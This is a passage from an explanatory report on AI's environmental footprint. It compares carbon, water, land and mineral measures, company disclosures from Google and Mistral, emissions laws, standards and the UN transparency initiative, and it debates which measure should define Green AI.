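Given that counterexample, the world totals for water and land are probably too high, because they apply a world average to all data centres and nearly half are in the United States. In the 2030 figures, all three footprints grow in proportion to electricity use, which assumes that the world's electricity mix won't change. If grids get cleaner by then, the carbon figure will also be too high.

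The water total is the least certain. The IEA estimated that data centres consumed about 560 billion litres in 2023, and the UN University's figure for 2025 is eight times that. Electricity use didn't grow nearly enough in two years to explain the gap, so it must come mostly from differences in method, most likely in how hydropower is treated. For water withdrawal, Li and colleagues give an American average of 44 litres per kilowatt-hour by one calculation and 386 by another that includes hydropower.

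Aczel and colleagues also estimate that training GPT-4 took 50 to 70 million kWh. Using the midpoint of that range and world averages, they get 25,000 tonnes of CO2e, 592 million litres of water and 0.9 km² of land. The carbon figure is above the range of earlier estimates, 3,088 to 18,870 tonnes. OpenAI hasn't published the energy use, so nobody outside the company can check the estimate.

The footprints leave out minerals, hardware manufacturing and the water that cools the data centres. They also count every litre of water equally, whether or not water is scarce. The report discusses these problems and warns that AI equipment could produce up to 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste a year by 2030. But because each of its footprints is electricity use multiplied by a factor, the report can show the levels conflicting when it compares two grids, but not when it compares two chips.

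### Scheduling for carbon or for water

Running jobs where or when electricity is clean reduces emissions, but Li and colleagues warn that it may increase water use. To reduce carbon, an operator would "follow the sun" by running jobs when solar power is plentiful. But those hours are often the hottest, when cooling evaporates the most water, so saving water might mean avoiding them.

They also found almost no correlation (0.06) between the carbon intensity and water intensity of Virginia's electricity over five days. Scheduling work by carbon intensity alone would therefore have made little difference to water use on average. Location mattered more. Training GPT-3 would have consumed 2.3 million litres of water in Ireland and 15.3 million in Washington State, with the same electricity use at the servers.

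Later researchers have tested the conflict in simulations. Attenni and colleagues simulated 100,000 short computing requests a day, divided among Microsoft data centres in Sweden, Texas, Iowa and Virginia. They compared running each request where it originated with sending it to the best site for one goal:

| Goal | Carbon | Water | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least carbon | −85% | +40% | +25% |
| Least water | +125% | −50% | −50% |
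| Least land | +15% | Less than 10% lower | −45% |

The figures are approximate, and the land figures can't be exactly right, because minimizing land use should save at least as much land as minimizing water use. When the goal was to minimize carbon, all the requests went to a single site. The paper names Iowa but gives Sweden's PUE for the site, and Swedish hydropower would explain the extra water.

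Giving the three goals equal weight produced a result close to that of minimizing land use alone, which had raised emissions by about 15%, rather than an even compromise. Delaying larger jobs in Amazon's data centres by up to two days, without moving them, reduced each footprint by only 6% to 12%.

However, a system can sometimes reduce both carbon and water use. *WaterWise* (Jiang, Basu Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheduler that weighs the two together. It reduced carbon by about 21% and water by about 14% compared with a scheduler that ignored both. *ThirstyFLOPS* (2025) also concludes that the two goals don't always compete, although the best hour to start a test program was different for carbon than for water.

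Including water in the decision doesn't guarantee that water use will fall. Iglesias Blanco and colleagues built a scheduler that gave carbon a weight of 71% and scarcity-weighted water 29%, in line with the European weights. They tested it by replaying 133,631 real computing jobs across sites in France, Britain, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. Compared with assigning sites at random, the scheduler reduced emissions by 42.8% but increased the water impact by 55.6%. That increase was from a very low level, because none of the sites is in an area with serious water stress.

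Their data also complicate the advice about the sun. In Spain, the carbon intensity of electricity is lowest around midday, and so is its water impact, because solar power replaces hydropower then. Running jobs at noon would therefore save carbon and water at the power stations, though the data centre might evaporate more water for cooling, which the study doesn't count.

All these results use average figures for each grid, not marginal ones, so they may overstate the real savings in carbon.

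### Replacing old chips

Buying more efficient chips can also set the levels against each other. A new server saves electricity from its first day, but making it has already caused emissions and used water and metals. The time it needs to make up for its manufacturing emissions is:

Break-even time = manufacturing emissions ÷ (power saved × PUE × carbon intensity)

Suppose site B replaces an old server that draws 5.5 kilowatts with a new one that does the same work with 5 kilowatts. With a PUE of 1.2, this saves 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 kWh every hour. At the rates the BLOOM team used, making a server with eight GPUs emits 2,500 + 8 × 150 = 3,700 kg of CO2e.

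On site B's grid, the new server cuts emissions by 0.6 × 50 = 30 grams an hour and would take about 123,000 hours, or 14 years of constant use, to break even. It will probably be scrapped long before then. On site A's grid, it would save 240 grams an hour and break even in 1.8 years. For a server that lasts six years, the upgrade reduces emissions only if the grid emits more than about 117 grams per kilowatt-hour.

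The same calculation works for water. If making the server takes 50,000 litres, the figure invented earlier, the grids change places:

| Time to break even | Site A's grid | Site B's grid |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 1.8 years | 14 years |
| Water | 5.7 years | 1.5 years |

On the hydropower grid, saving electricity saves a lot of water but little carbon. The real amount of water could be quite different, because Jiang and colleagues estimate it from the electricity that manufacturing uses. Their estimate leaves out the very pure water that factories need to make chips.

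The new server may never offset the mineral depletion caused by making it. Falk and colleagues attributed 71% of the mineral depletion from training GPT-4 to making the GPUs, which they assumed would last three years. Suppose electricity caused the remaining 29%, and a new GPU containing the same metals replaced one of those GPUs. If the new GPU used a tenth less electricity, it would have to run for over 70 years to offset the depletion from making it. If it used half as much, it would have to run for about 15 years.

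With a bigger efficiency gain, the new server would break even on carbon much sooner. If it drew half as much power as the old one, it would break even in four months on site A's grid and in 2.6 years on site B's.

When deciding whether to replace a server, only the new server's manufacturing emissions count, because the emissions from making the old one have already happened and scrapping it won't undo them. The usual method, which gives each job a share of its server's manufacturing emissions, can therefore lead to the wrong answer. It might assign 83 grams an hour to both the old server and the new one, and the new one would then always look better because it uses less electricity.

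### The rebound effect

A more efficient system can also lead to a larger footprint if people use it more. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, apply an observation by the economist William Stanley Jevons to AI. In 19th-century England, engines that needed less coal for the same work made coal power cheaper, and the country burned more coal.

Some researchers argue that the debate about AI has concentrated on direct impacts, such as the electricity and water that data centres use, and neglected indirect ones. They think better technology alone can't ensure less harm, because the harm also depends on business incentives, government policy and social habits. They want studies to combine life cycle assessment with social and economic analysis.

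Economists measure rebound as the part of the expected saving that doesn't happen:

Rebound = 1 − actual saving ÷ expected saving

The chatbot in the first section used 1,000 kWh a day before its developers halved the energy per answer, so they could expect to save 500 kWh a day. If cheaper answers led people to ask for 50% more, the chatbot would use 750 kWh and save only 250 kWh, a rebound of 50%. If people asked for three times as many, it would use 1,500 kWh, a rebound of 200%. When the rebound is above 100%, total energy use rises, which is known as Jevons's paradox.

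Data centres' electricity use keeps rising even though the energy per AI task is falling fast, which is at least consistent with a large rebound. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* projects that this use will roughly double from its 2025 level to 1,000 TWh by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026. Aczel and colleagues cite the rebound effect as a reason efficiency won't be enough, and also recommend budgets for electricity or computing time.

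But none of these figures measures how much of the growth is due to efficiency. People may use AI more because it has become more capable, or because companies have built it into search engines and phones without asking users. Measuring the rebound requires knowing how much use would have grown if efficiency had stayed the same, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

Energy savings alone may have only a small effect. Electricity is only part of the cost of an answer, so halving it lowers the price by much less than half. Many users also pay a fixed subscription or nothing, so they may not notice a change in cost. But a model that needs less energy per answer usually needs less time on the chip too, which also lowers the cost because chips are expensive.

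A shortage of power could produce a large rebound even if users never respond to prices. The IEA says that slow grid connections and shortages of equipment are holding back the growth of data centres. A company that can't get more electricity will probably use whatever it saves to answer more requests or train larger models. Its total electricity use then stays at the limit, so the rebound is about 100%.

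There is little research on this question. Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026), in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, reviewed 523 studies of AI's environmental impacts and found that only 11% considered wider effects such as rebound. Of these, 53% presented AI's impact as mainly positive, compared with 92% of studies that looked at a particular application. These percentages don't measure the size of the impact. *Beyond Efficiency* (2026) concludes from a systematic review of only ten studies that wider feedback often limits efficiency gains.

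When rebound combines with a change of location, the measures can move in different directions. Suppose the chatbot's developers double its efficiency by halving the energy per answer, and move the service from site A's grid to site B's. If use triples, the chatbot consumes 50% more electricity. Its emissions from electricity fall from 400 kg to 75 kg a day, but the water needed to generate that electricity rises from 1,500 to 9,000 litres.

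### When the levels agree

Using less energy normally lowers all three footprints if the hardware, place and time stay the same. Only the servers' energy use changes in the formulas, so if a better algorithm reduces the job at site A from 1,000 to 800 kWh, electricity, carbon and water all fall by 20%. The job also finishes sooner, so its share of the hardware's impact falls too.

Aczel and colleagues calculate that a concise mode that shortened ChatGPT's answers and cut the energy per prompt by a quarter would save 87 to 98 million kWh a year, assuming 0.42 watt-hours per prompt and no change in the number of prompts. Lower settings for video can save even more, since halving the number of frames reduces the energy by about 75%.

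Saving energy by running the chips more slowly is an exception, because it keeps the hardware busy for longer. If the job at site A used 10% less electricity but took 20% more time, it would save 120 kWh, but its share of the manufacturing emissions would rise from about 17 kg to 20 kg. Its carbon footprint would therefore go up on a grid that emits less than about 28 grams per kilowatt-hour, such as France's, which emits 19 grams in the data from Iglesias Blanco and colleagues. However, the extra hours only matter if the server has other work waiting.

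Cooling is another exception. Li and colleagues note that dry coolers use no water at the data centre but usually need more electricity. If dry coolers raised site A's PUE from 1.2 to 1.3, the job would use 100 kWh more and emit 40 kg more. It would save 200 litres of water at the site and add 150 at the power stations, so total water use would fall by 50 litres. At site B, the same change would save 220 litres at the site and add 660 at the power stations, so total water use would rise by 440 litres. Site B's operator could still report that the site used no cooling water.

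## What do companies, standards and laws report?

AI companies publish very little about the environmental impact of individual models. Two of the fullest disclosures came out in the summer of 2025, when Mistral released a life cycle assessment and Google released energy, carbon and water figures for its Gemini assistant. Mistral's carbon figure for one answer is about 35 times Google's, but much of that gap exists because the companies counted different things.

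### Google's median prompt

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured Google's servers while they answered real users. The researchers, who all worked for Google, recorded the power at each machine's power supply. They included the machines that Google keeps idle in reserve and multiplied by the data centre's PUE. Dividing by the number of prompts gave 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt in May 2025:

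| Component | Energy | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| CPUs and memory | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 Wh | 8% |

Benchmarks such as ML.ENERGY mainly count the energy used by the AI chips (the first row). To imitate them, Elsworth and colleagues counted only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres and got 0.10 watt-hours. Including the other rows and more typical machines made the figure 2.4 times as high.

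To calculate the carbon footprint, Google multiplied 0.24 watt-hours by 94 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, which gives 0.023 grams. Another 0.010 grams, mostly from making the hardware, brings the total to 0.033 grams, which Google rounds to 0.03. The 94 grams is a market-based figure, which means Google gets credit for the clean power it buys.

The water figure is 0.26 millilitres, or about five drops. It covers only cooling, at 1.15 litres for each kilowatt-hour that reaches the computing equipment.

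The calculation leaves out training, data storage, users' devices and the network outside the data centre, and has no figures for land or minerals. Google Cloud nevertheless described the method as "the most complete view of AI's overall footprint". That description was reasonable for the energy measurement, which covered more of the equipment than the benchmarks did, but it was not reasonable for the overall footprint.

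### An average of one model

Google's figure for the "median prompt" is one model's average energy per prompt, not the energy used by the middle prompt in a ranking of all prompts. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranked the models by that average, and published the average for the model that answered the prompt at the halfway point. They preferred a median because a few very demanding prompts can raise the mean a lot.

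Suppose an assistant has a small model that averages 0.24 watt-hours per prompt and a large one that averages 2. If the small model answers 55% of the prompts, the median by this method is 0.24 watt-hours, but the mean is 1.03. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would give less than a quarter of the actual total energy use.

The median can also drop suddenly. If the small model had answered only 45% of the prompts a year earlier, the median would have been 2 watt-hours then and would since have fallen more than eightfold, while the mean fell by only 15%.

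Elsworth and colleagues at Google report that the energy used by the median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. They attribute a 23-fold reduction to better models and a 1.4-fold reduction to busier machines. Moving most users to a smaller model would presumably count toward the 23-fold reduction. They don't publish the mean or each model's share of the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much the mean energy per prompt fell.

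The carbon footprint of the median prompt fell even more, by a factor of 44, partly because Google bought clean power. The market-based carbon intensity that Google used fell from 135 to 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, while the location-based intensity fell only from 366 to 345.

### The dispute over five drops

Calma interviewed two researchers for The Verge article *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops*, and both called Google's figures misleading. Shaolei Ren, a co-author of the water study by Li and colleagues, said Google was "hiding the critical information". Alex de Vries-Gao, who studies the energy use of data centres, said readers saw only "the tip of the iceberg".

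They had three main objections:

- The water figure omits the water that power stations use.
- The carbon figure is only market-based, although the Greenhouse Gas Protocol calls for a location-based one as well.
- Google compared its median with other researchers' averages and didn't give the length of the prompts.

A Google spokesperson told Calma that the company was open to submitting the paper for peer review later. The company declined to answer her other questions on the record.

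The paper includes the location-based carbon intensity, 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, so readers can correct the carbon figure. At that intensity, the electricity for a median prompt causes 0.083 grams of emissions. Adding the 0.010 grams for hardware gives 0.093 grams, almost three times the published figure.

The blogger Andy Masley did a similar calculation for water in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, where he complained that Calma's article criticized the missing water without estimating it. He assumed an American average of 4.52 litres per kilowatt-hour for power stations and 0.3 watt-hours per prompt, and got a total of 1.62 millilitres per prompt. With Google's 0.24 watt-hours, the total is 1.34 millilitres, about five times Google's water figure. Also using the UN University's world average of 9.9 litres per kilowatt-hour would make it 2.6 millilitres.

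Masley considers the omission harmless because Google states clearly that it counts only water used in data centres. But he agrees with Ren that one of Google's comparisons was unfair. Elsworth and colleagues described Gemini's figure of 0.26 millilitres as "orders of magnitude less" than earlier estimates of 45 to 50, but Ren's estimate of up to 50 also includes water used by power stations. According to Masley, the American average in Ren's study was 16.9 millilitres, so the corrected Gemini figure is still less than a tenth of it.

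Google left out most of the water, as the critics say, but Masley is right that the amount per prompt is small either way. Calculating Gemini's total water use would require the mean per prompt and the number of prompts. Google's figure covers only text prompts from May 2025, so it doesn't apply to video or to the long agent sessions that have since become common.

### Mistral's life cycle assessment

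Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) covers carbon, water and minerals for the Mistral Large 2 model. The consultancy Carbone 4 carried out the study with support from ADEME, the French agency for ecological transition. Two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed it.

Mistral published two sets of results. One is for a 400-token answer from its assistant, Le Chat, and the other is for training the model and running it for 18 months:

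| | One answer | Training and use |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | 1.14 g CO2e | 20,400 tonnes CO2e |
| Water | 45 ml | 281,000 cubic metres |
| Mineral depletion | 0.16 mg antimony equivalent | 660 kg antimony equivalent |

These figures include the manufacture of the servers and use location-based carbon accounting. They exclude users' own devices.

Mistral dates the results in the right-hand column to January 2025, "after 18 months of usage", but it released Large 2 only six months earlier, in July 2024. The total might include earlier models or a forecast of future use, but Mistral doesn't explain the discrepancy.

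Mistral recommends that companies track how much of a model's lifetime impact comes from answering requests, but it doesn't publish that share for Large 2. Its results suggest an upper limit on the share of emissions. At 0.16 milligrams per answer, about 4.1 billion answers would account for all 660 kg of mineral depletion, leaving nothing for training. That many answers would emit about 4,700 tonnes of CO2e, or 23% of the total. The same calculation with water gives a looser limit of 35%. So most of the emissions came from developing the model, if the average answer resembled the 400-token one and the per-answer and total figures have the same boundary.

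The mineral results are the hardest to check. Mistral explains the unit in a footnote, where it equates mining a kilogram of copper with 0.000000161 kg of antimony equivalent. That is 0.16 milligrams, the same as its figure for one answer. Taken literally, every answer would deplete the world's minerals as much as mining a kilogram of copper, which can't be right. The error is probably in the footnote rather than the results, but nobody can confirm this without the full calculation.

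Mistral calls the study "a first approximation". It says it had to approximate the impact of making the chips because there was no reliable inventory of the materials and energy needed to make a GPU. In *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI*, Carbone 4 asks Nvidia and other suppliers to publish more information. The consultancy says manufacturing accounted for a significant share of the footprint, though electricity was the main source of emissions.

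Mistral also didn't publish how much electricity an answer takes. Readers can't calculate it from the carbon figure, because Mistral doesn't name the grids. If all of the 1.14 grams came from electricity, an answer would need 2.9 watt-hours on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, but 23 watt-hours on one that emits 50.

### Why the figures per answer don't compare

Google and Mistral made different choices at almost every step:

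| | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Functional unit | Median text prompt, length not stated | One 400-token answer |
| Energy | 0.24 Wh | Not published |
| Carbon | 0.03 g CO2e | 1.14 g CO2e |
| Water | 0.26 ml | 45 ml |
| Minerals | Not included | 0.16 mg antimony equivalent |
| Carbon accounting | Market-based | Location-based |
| Source of water figure | Cooling | Whole supply chain |
| Making the hardware | Carbon only | All three impacts |
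| Outside review | None at publication | Two consultancies |

Public data can correct for two of these differences. Location-based accounting raises Google's carbon figure to 0.093 grams and shrinks the gap between the companies from 35-fold to 12-fold. Including American power stations raises Google's water figure to 1.34 millilitres and shrinks the gap from 173-fold to 34-fold.

Differences in the companies' models, chips, locations and answer lengths probably all contribute to the remaining gap. Mistral found that an answer's impact is roughly proportional to the model's size, so a company whose typical user gets a small model would have a lower figure for that reason alone. Without Google's answer lengths or Mistral's energy use, nobody can work out which company runs its models more efficiently.

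OpenAI has published even less. In a June 2025 blog post, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the average ChatGPT prompt uses 0.34 watt-hours of electricity and about 0.3 millilitres of water. Elsworth and colleagues point out that he gave no method or boundary. Dividing the water figure by the energy figure gives a little under one litre per kilowatt-hour, which is close to Google's rate for cooling, so his water figure probably also leaves out the water used by power stations.

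Newer assessments have come from smaller projects. In *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026) assess a model trained on Jean Zay, the French supercomputer that also trained BLOOM. They complain that most published estimates include little information about manufacturing, water or the computing centre itself. Their assessment covers pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a language model, so it can't be compared with a figure for one answer.

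### Company totals

The largest technology companies publish their total emissions every year. Cruz, writing for the software consultancy GreenSeal, collected the latest figures. Cruz (2026), in *How AI quietly rewrote Big Tech's climate promises*, calculated most of the percentages from the companies' own tables:

| Company | Latest total | Change since base year |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 80.9 million tonnes (2025) | +58% since 2019 |
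| Microsoft | 20.3 million tonnes (2025) | +58% since 2020 |
| Google | 14.5 million tonnes (2025) | +81% since 2019 |
| Meta | 8.2 million tonnes (2024) | +60% since 2020 |

All four companies name data centres or AI as a cause of the growth. But their totals also cover other activities, from delivery vans to video streaming, and don't show AI separately. Eric Masanet, who studies data centres at the University of California, Santa Barbara, said in Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) that most, if not all, sustainability reports in the industry have "no line item for AI".

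The totals also depend on accounting choices. Google's total of 14.5 million tonnes excludes about 4.4 million that the Greenhouse Gas Protocol would require it to include. Microsoft's emissions rose 25% in a year, partly because it paused its purchases of certain renewable energy certificates, which would have raised its market-based total even if it had added no servers.

Internet Policy Review's *Not greenwashing, but still…* recalculated the 2024 emissions totals with location-based electricity and the full supply chain. Microsoft's total rose from 15.5 to 25.2 million tonnes and Google's from 15.2 to 23.4 million. The article criticizes the rules for allowing the lower totals, but doesn't accuse the companies of breaking them.

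### What the start-ups publish

By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had published no emissions totals, net-zero pledges or sustainability reports, according to Raimonde and Maxwell's Bloomberg article *AI Giants Are Quiet on Climate in Sign of Post-ESG Wall Street* (2026). Both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had joined Frontier, a coalition that pays for carbon removal. Raimonde and Maxwell attribute the lack of reporting partly to investors, who used to demand such reports and now rarely do.

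Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress under five headings, which concern AI safety, democracy, prosperity and the sharing of AI's benefits. None is about the environment. In November, Worland wrote in *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO* (2026) that Anthropic was relying on gas to power its new data centres while saying little about the consequences for the climate.

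When a company doesn't publish its emissions, critics have to estimate them. In December 2026, the legal group ClientEarth and the Dutch group Leitmotiv filed a complaint about OpenAI's emissions with UN human rights experts. They fault the company for not documenting its emissions or its plans to reduce them. OpenAI replied that it works with partners that prioritize clean energy, according to Bot Mutiny's *ClientEarth and Leitmotiv File UN Complaint Over OpenAI Emissions, WIRED Reports* (2026).

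*Why OpenAI's Climate Impact is a Human Rights Issue* (Nowak and van Veen, 2026) gives the groups' estimate of OpenAI's emissions between 2026 and 2030 as 115.78 million metric tons, while Bot Mutiny gives it as more than 127 million tons. These are almost certainly the same estimate in different units, because 115.78 million metric tons equals 127.6 million American short tons.

Both articles compare the estimate with the combined annual emissions of Norway and Ireland. The estimate covers five years, so the average is about 23 million metric tons a year. It includes electricity, construction and components such as GPUs, but not the private gas plants being built for some data centres. OpenAI could correct the estimate by publishing its own figures.

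### California's emissions law

A California law, SB 253, now requires some of this information from companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue. Marketplace puts their number at about 2,500, including the big AI companies. The detailed regulation took effect on October 12, 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026), and the first deadline followed in November.

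California law requires companies to report Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions, which come from their own operations and the electricity they buy. It would also have required Scope 3 reports, covering suppliers, from 2027. A federal appeals court halted the Scope 3 requirement hours before the law's first reporting deadline but let the Scope 1 and 2 rules stand (Mirza, 2026, *What’s next for California’s climate laws following an appeals court split decision*). The state could still appeal to the Supreme Court.

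The ruling matters more for AI developers than for most companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, and emissions from rented servers generally fall under Scope 3 for the customer. A start-up could therefore comply fully while reporting little more than its office emissions. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would report the electricity for the servers they rent out, but not which customers used it.

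### European rules on energy and water

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Annex XI requires developers to document the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". If they don't know the figure, they may estimate it from the computing resources used. This is less demanding than the detailed documentation of energy use reported by The Decoder, a trade publication.

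This documentation isn't public, but the developer has to provide it if the EU's AI Office or a national authority asks. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers on a large scale. Regulators can consider the energy used in training, among other factors, when they decide whether a model poses such a risk, but as a sign of how capable the model is, not of its environmental impact.

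A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes how developers can comply with the Act. On its documentation form, developers report the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours. For inference, they report only the number of operations a model needs for a benchmark task. Operation counts are a poor guide to energy, so the form gives little information about how much energy inference uses. Neither the Act's energy clause nor the form covers carbon, water or minerals.

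A separate EU scheme covers data centres rather than models. A 2024 regulation requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report every year to a European database on their energy and water use, their share of renewable energy and the amount of waste heat they reuse. The scheme uses these figures to calculate indicators that include PUE and WUE.

The data centre scheme therefore covers only one part of the third level, the water used on site. It also doesn't separate AI from other computing. The regulation keeps the data for individual sites confidential, so the public sees only totals for each country and for the EU.

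### Technical standards

Standards tell companies how to calculate a figure but don't usually oblige them to publish it. ISO/IEC 21031, from 2024, defines a score called software carbon intensity:

Score = (energy × carbon intensity + embodied emissions) ÷ functional unit

The standard lets the developer choose the functional unit, such as one prompt or one user. It uses the carbon intensity of the region where the software runs, and a company can't lower its score by buying carbon offsets. Google's median prompt would score about 0.09 grams if the calculation used the company's location-based average instead of the regional figures. Two companies' scores wouldn't be comparable if one counted prompts and the other counted users, and the standard covers only greenhouse gases.

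In 2025, ISO and its partner IEC also published ISO/IEC TR 20226, a technical report on the environmental sustainability of AI systems. It takes a wider view, but a technical report only gives information and sets no requirements.

The French standards body AFNOR went further in 2024 with Spec 2314, a voluntary specification on "frugal AI". It includes the method Mistral followed for assessing environmental impacts over the life cycle. It also distinguishes an efficient AI service, which delivers its output with few resources, from a frugal one, whose developer must first ask whether the task needs AI at all. Part of the specification therefore covers decisions that can't be made by measuring energy use.

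The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has had a life cycle method for digital equipment and services, Recommendation L.1410, for more than a decade. It can be applied to AI, but it wasn't designed for questions such as how to divide the impact of training among billions of answers. Mistral complained in 2025 that there was no standard for the environmental accounting of language models. It proposed requiring companies to publish both the total impact of training a model and the impact of one answer.

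### The UN initiative

UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative on June 23, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *UN Unveils Proposal to Monitor AI’s Environmental Impact* (2026) quotes him asking every major AI company to publish its "carbon, water and land footprints". He also asked companies to run all their data centres on renewable energy by 2030.

These are the three footprints in the UN University's report of the same month, which inspired the initiative. The list does not include minerals. UN University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026) describes the aim as making impacts public and comparable across companies. Comparable figures would need common rules on boundaries and accounting, but the announcement contains none. Without them, a company using Google's method and one using Mistral's could both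 claim to have disclosed their carbon and water footprints.

The two requests can also conflict, since switching to hydropower would help a company meet the UN's renewable energy goal but could greatly increase its water footprint. Nuclear power doesn't count towards the renewable energy goal. St. John (2026) notes in *AI companies should release environmental impact, commit to clean energy* that Amazon and Google plan to use nuclear as well as solar power, so they could meet their own clean energy goals and still miss the UN's.

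The initiative is voluntary. UN University's announcement doesn't name any company that had agreed to take part, and neither does *UN chief calls on AI firms to come clean on environmental costs* (2026), the Reuters report on the launch in The Straits Times. Kaveh Madani, who led the UN University study, presented disclosure as in the companies' interest, calling it a chance to correct "wrong perceptions" of AI that he blamed on disinformation campaigns.

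### Verification and coverage

The rules and requests differ in what they cover and in who gets to see the results:

| Rule | Level of measurement | What companies report | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Energy | Known or estimated energy use of a model | Regulators, on request |
| EU code of practice | Energy, operation count | Energy for training, operations for inference | Regulators, on request |
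| EU data centre scheme | Energy, some water | Energy and on-site water for each large data centre | Regulators; the public sees totals |
| California's SB 253 | Carbon | A company's Scope 1 and 2 emissions | The public |
| UN initiative | Carbon, water, land | Footprints of AI systems | The public, if companies take part |

The binding European rules concentrate on energy, which has the practical advantage that an inspector can check a data centre's reported figure against its meters and electricity bills. Checking how much of that energy one model used is harder because models share machines, but the operator's records show which jobs ran where. The AI Act makes checking harder by accepting estimates based on computing resources, which can be far too high.

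An inspector checking a carbon footprint must examine the same energy records, as well as the emission factors and contracts. Two honest accountants can still reach different figures. For example, the footprint of Google's median prompt is 0.033 or 0.093 grams, depending on which of two accepted methods the company uses. A law that requires a carbon figure therefore has to name the method, or companies will tend to choose the one that gives the lower number.

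The water used by power stations and the minerals in chips are harder still to check, because the records belong to other companies, often in other countries. An inspector who visited Mistral could confirm how many GPUs it used and for how long, but not how much copper the factories wasted making them. A legal duty to report these impacts would mostly produce estimates from the same few databases. A company could report a lower impact by choosing a different database, and a regulator would have trouble proving that it had done anything wrong.

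However, a law that covered only energy would favour site A over site B, although the job emits seven times as much at site A. It would also give companies no reason to keep their servers longer or to avoid places short of water.

Lawmakers could avoid part of this choice by asking companies to report their electricity use at each location, their on-site water use and the number and type of their chips, instead of their footprints. Inspectors could check every item, and researchers could calculate carbon, water and mineral footprints with the same method for all companies, then recalculate them when emission factors improved. The EU's data centre scheme already collects energy and water figures for individual sites, but its confidentiality rule prevents outsiders from using them for such calculations. Companies argue that these details reveal business secrets, since competitors could roughly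 estimate a site's computing power from its electricity use.

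## Which level should define Green AI?

The broadest level, ecological footprint, best describes the aim of Green AI, but it doesn't give researchers a single number to compare. Much of the disagreement comes from treating a field's aim and its measurements as one choice. Medical researchers often measure blood pressure when their goal is to prevent heart attacks, and Green AI researchers can likewise measure electricity use to serve a wider goal.

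### The case for energy efficiency

Defining Green AI by energy efficiency rewards researchers for improvements they made themselves. Someone who designs an algorithm can make it use less electricity, but usually can't choose the university's power supply or the mine that produced the copper in its GPUs. They can also test the algorithm's electricity use on their own computer, and other laboratories can repeat the test.

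It may also let more people take part in research. Schwartz and colleagues noted in 2019 that training Grover, a language model from their own institute, took 256 TPU chips for two weeks and cost an estimated $25,000. Nobody could reproduce the best results of BERT-large, a Google model, on a single GPU. *Towards Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still describes Green AI mainly as getting comparable results with less energy and data and more efficient training, but also links the term to inclusivity and equity.

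The social argument is about money, though. It is a good reason to publish what research costs, as Schwartz and colleagues also recommended, but cost and energy use can differ. A laboratory with a donated old GPU, for example, does cheap research that wastes electricity.

Efficiency is also hard to compare. *Towards Green Automated Machine Learning* (2021) calls energy use a bad measure of an approach's efficiency, because it depends heavily on the hardware, but an excellent measure of the footprint of one experiment on one machine. The paper also disputes that operation counts are independent of hardware, since the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, can change how many operations the chip performs. Schwartz and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the count from the model's design, but the program may perform a different number of operations when it runs.

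Wright, Igel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiency is Not Enough*, looked at data on the training of 423,624 neural networks of the same general type. Networks with the same number of parameters took very different amounts of time and energy to train. They also point out that many "efficient" methods save energy at only one stage. In knowledge distillation, for example, a small model learns to imitate a large one. The small model uses little energy to run, but someone has to train the large one first.

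### The case for carbon

Climate policy sets targets for greenhouse gas emissions, so a carbon footprint shows how much AI adds to the problem those targets address. It also reflects where the computing happens. Chiu (2026), in *Position: Carbon Footprint Reporting Should Be Routine in ML Research*, calculates that running a GPU for 1,000 hours emits 6 kg of CO2 in Quebec and 195 kg in Australia. An energy efficiency score would be the same in both places. Chiu argues that anyone who calls a method efficient must specify "efficient at what".

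In *Beyond State-of-the-Art*, McGinness, Pagendam and Offner (2026) want every AI paper to state how much CO2 its experiments emitted. They compare this to keeping a food diary, which can lead people to eat better, but they don't test whether reporting emissions would lead researchers to emit less. Their own study emitted 2.49 kg of CO2.

A drawback of the carbon footprint is that it describes an experiment better than a method. *A Beginner's Guide to Power and Energy Measurement and Estimation* (2024) gives the example of someone who trains an existing model further. That person will use their own local grid, so the original developer's footprint may not indicate how much the extra training will emit.

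To be fair to researchers whose grids burn coal, Chiu suggests publishing energy use alongside carbon and converting everyone's energy use to carbon at one reference carbon intensity, as the LLaMA paper did. This conversion removes the effect of location, but accounting for that effect was a main reason for measuring carbon.

Place also drops out when researchers don't know where a model runs. McGinness and colleagues suggest estimating the emissions from a commercial chatbot in three steps:

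1. Multiply the number of tokens by twice the number of active parameters, which they assume to be 50 billion for a leading model, to get the number of operations.
2. Convert the operations into energy with Nvidia's published figures for its chips.
3. Convert the energy into CO2 with the average carbon intensity of American electricity.

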